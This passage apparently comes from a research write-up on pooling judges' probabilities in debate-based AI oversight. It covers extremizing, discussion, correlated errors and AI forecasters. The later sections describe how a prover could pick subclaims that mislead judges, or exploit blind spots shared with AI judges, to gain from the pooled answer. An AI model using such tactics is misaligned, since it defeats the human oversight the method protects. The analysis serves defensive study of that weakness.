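The method gives a verdict rather than a probability, so a developer would need a record of its results to know how far to trust it. It also depends on judges estimating realistically how often people are misled. If a prover finds a subclaim that misleads every judge, there is no correct minority for the method to identify.

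### Discussion before judging

No rule for pooling probabilities can recover information that the probabilities do not contain. Suppose two switches are set at random, a lamp is on when exactly one of them is up, and each of two judges has seen one switch (Neyman and Roughgarden describe the same example with random bits). Each judge can only give a probability of 0.5 that the lamp is on, so the pooled probability is also 0.5, although the judges could work out the answer by talking to each other. Judges may miss a flaw in an argument in the same way if one knows the statistics and another knows the subject.

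UK AISI asks whether discussion before rating would improve supervision, and notes that discussion can have an outsize effect on a group's accuracy, citing 2018 work by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports a similar result for language models, in which deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. The copies may have had little new information to exchange, though the study did not test this explanation.

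The developer should extremize less after the judges have discussed a subclaim. If the two judges at the start of this section tell each other what they have seen, both should move from 0.8 to 0.94. Adding their log-odds after that would count the same evidence twice and give 0.996. A persuasive judge can also spread a mistake. If every judge gives a probability before and after the discussion, the developer can use subclaims with known answers to check whether the discussion helped.

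### Adding AI forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that averaging several independent forecasts from the system did much better than using one, but that going beyond a handful added little. We would expect this if averaging mostly removes random errors. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging helps in geopolitical tournaments almost entirely by removing such errors, whereas methods such as prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

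Averaging forecasts from different forecasters improves accuracy more than averaging repeated forecasts from one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) starts from the fact that the squared error of an averaged forecast exactly equals the forecasters' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. If three judges say 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, averaging therefore gives a squared error only 0.0017 lower than the judges' average squared error. The paper found that the best way to divide five forecasts among several AI models was to take two from one model and one each from three others.

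Pooling human judgements with those of AI systems does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and 20 language models assessed new business ventures. The combined assessments of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone. Pooling all the models, all the people, or both groups together also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

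An equal average of two forecasters beats the better one only if the other is not much worse. If their errors are unrelated, the average is better as long as the weaker forecaster's typical error is less than 1.73 times the stronger one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times. This helps explain why *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the other forecasters.

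In the COVID-19 debates, people and GPT-4o's imitations of them agreed only slightly more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.1 between their mistakes, so pooling their judgements might have helped. But an AI judge built from the same model as the debaters may share their blind spots, which the prover could learn to exploit.

Judges can also consult an AI system before they answer. The survey cites a preregistered study in which this made human forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was told to be overconfident. However, if several judges consult the same assistant, their errors will become more correlated.

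### Subclaims an opponent has selected

An extremizing factor that works on ordinary questions can increase the error on subclaims that a prover has chosen. Suppose that on ordinary subclaims a factor of 2.43 correctly turns an average probability of 0.75 into 0.94. The prover finds subclaims that judges also give 0.75 on average, but only half of them are true. The plain average is then 0.25 too high, and the extremized average is 0.44 too high. If the pooled probability serves as the final answer in prover-estimator debate and the estimator accurately says 0.5, extremizing raises the prover's average gain from 0.25 to 0.44.

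Baron and colleagues left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5. A prover would look for such questions, and any factor above 1 makes the pooled forecast worse on them. Neyman and Roughgarden's worst-case guarantee would not help either. It lets an adversary choose what the experts know but assumes that they draw the right conclusions from it, and a prover can look for subclaims on which judges fail to do so.

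The developer could fit the factor on subclaims that provers have recently selected, but this might take hundreds of known answers each time the provers changed their strategy. Using the plain average in the meantime is not safe, because it is 0.19 too low on the ordinary subclaims. A prover facing an accurate estimator could choose one of those subclaims, claim that the estimate of 0.94 is too high, and earn 0.19.
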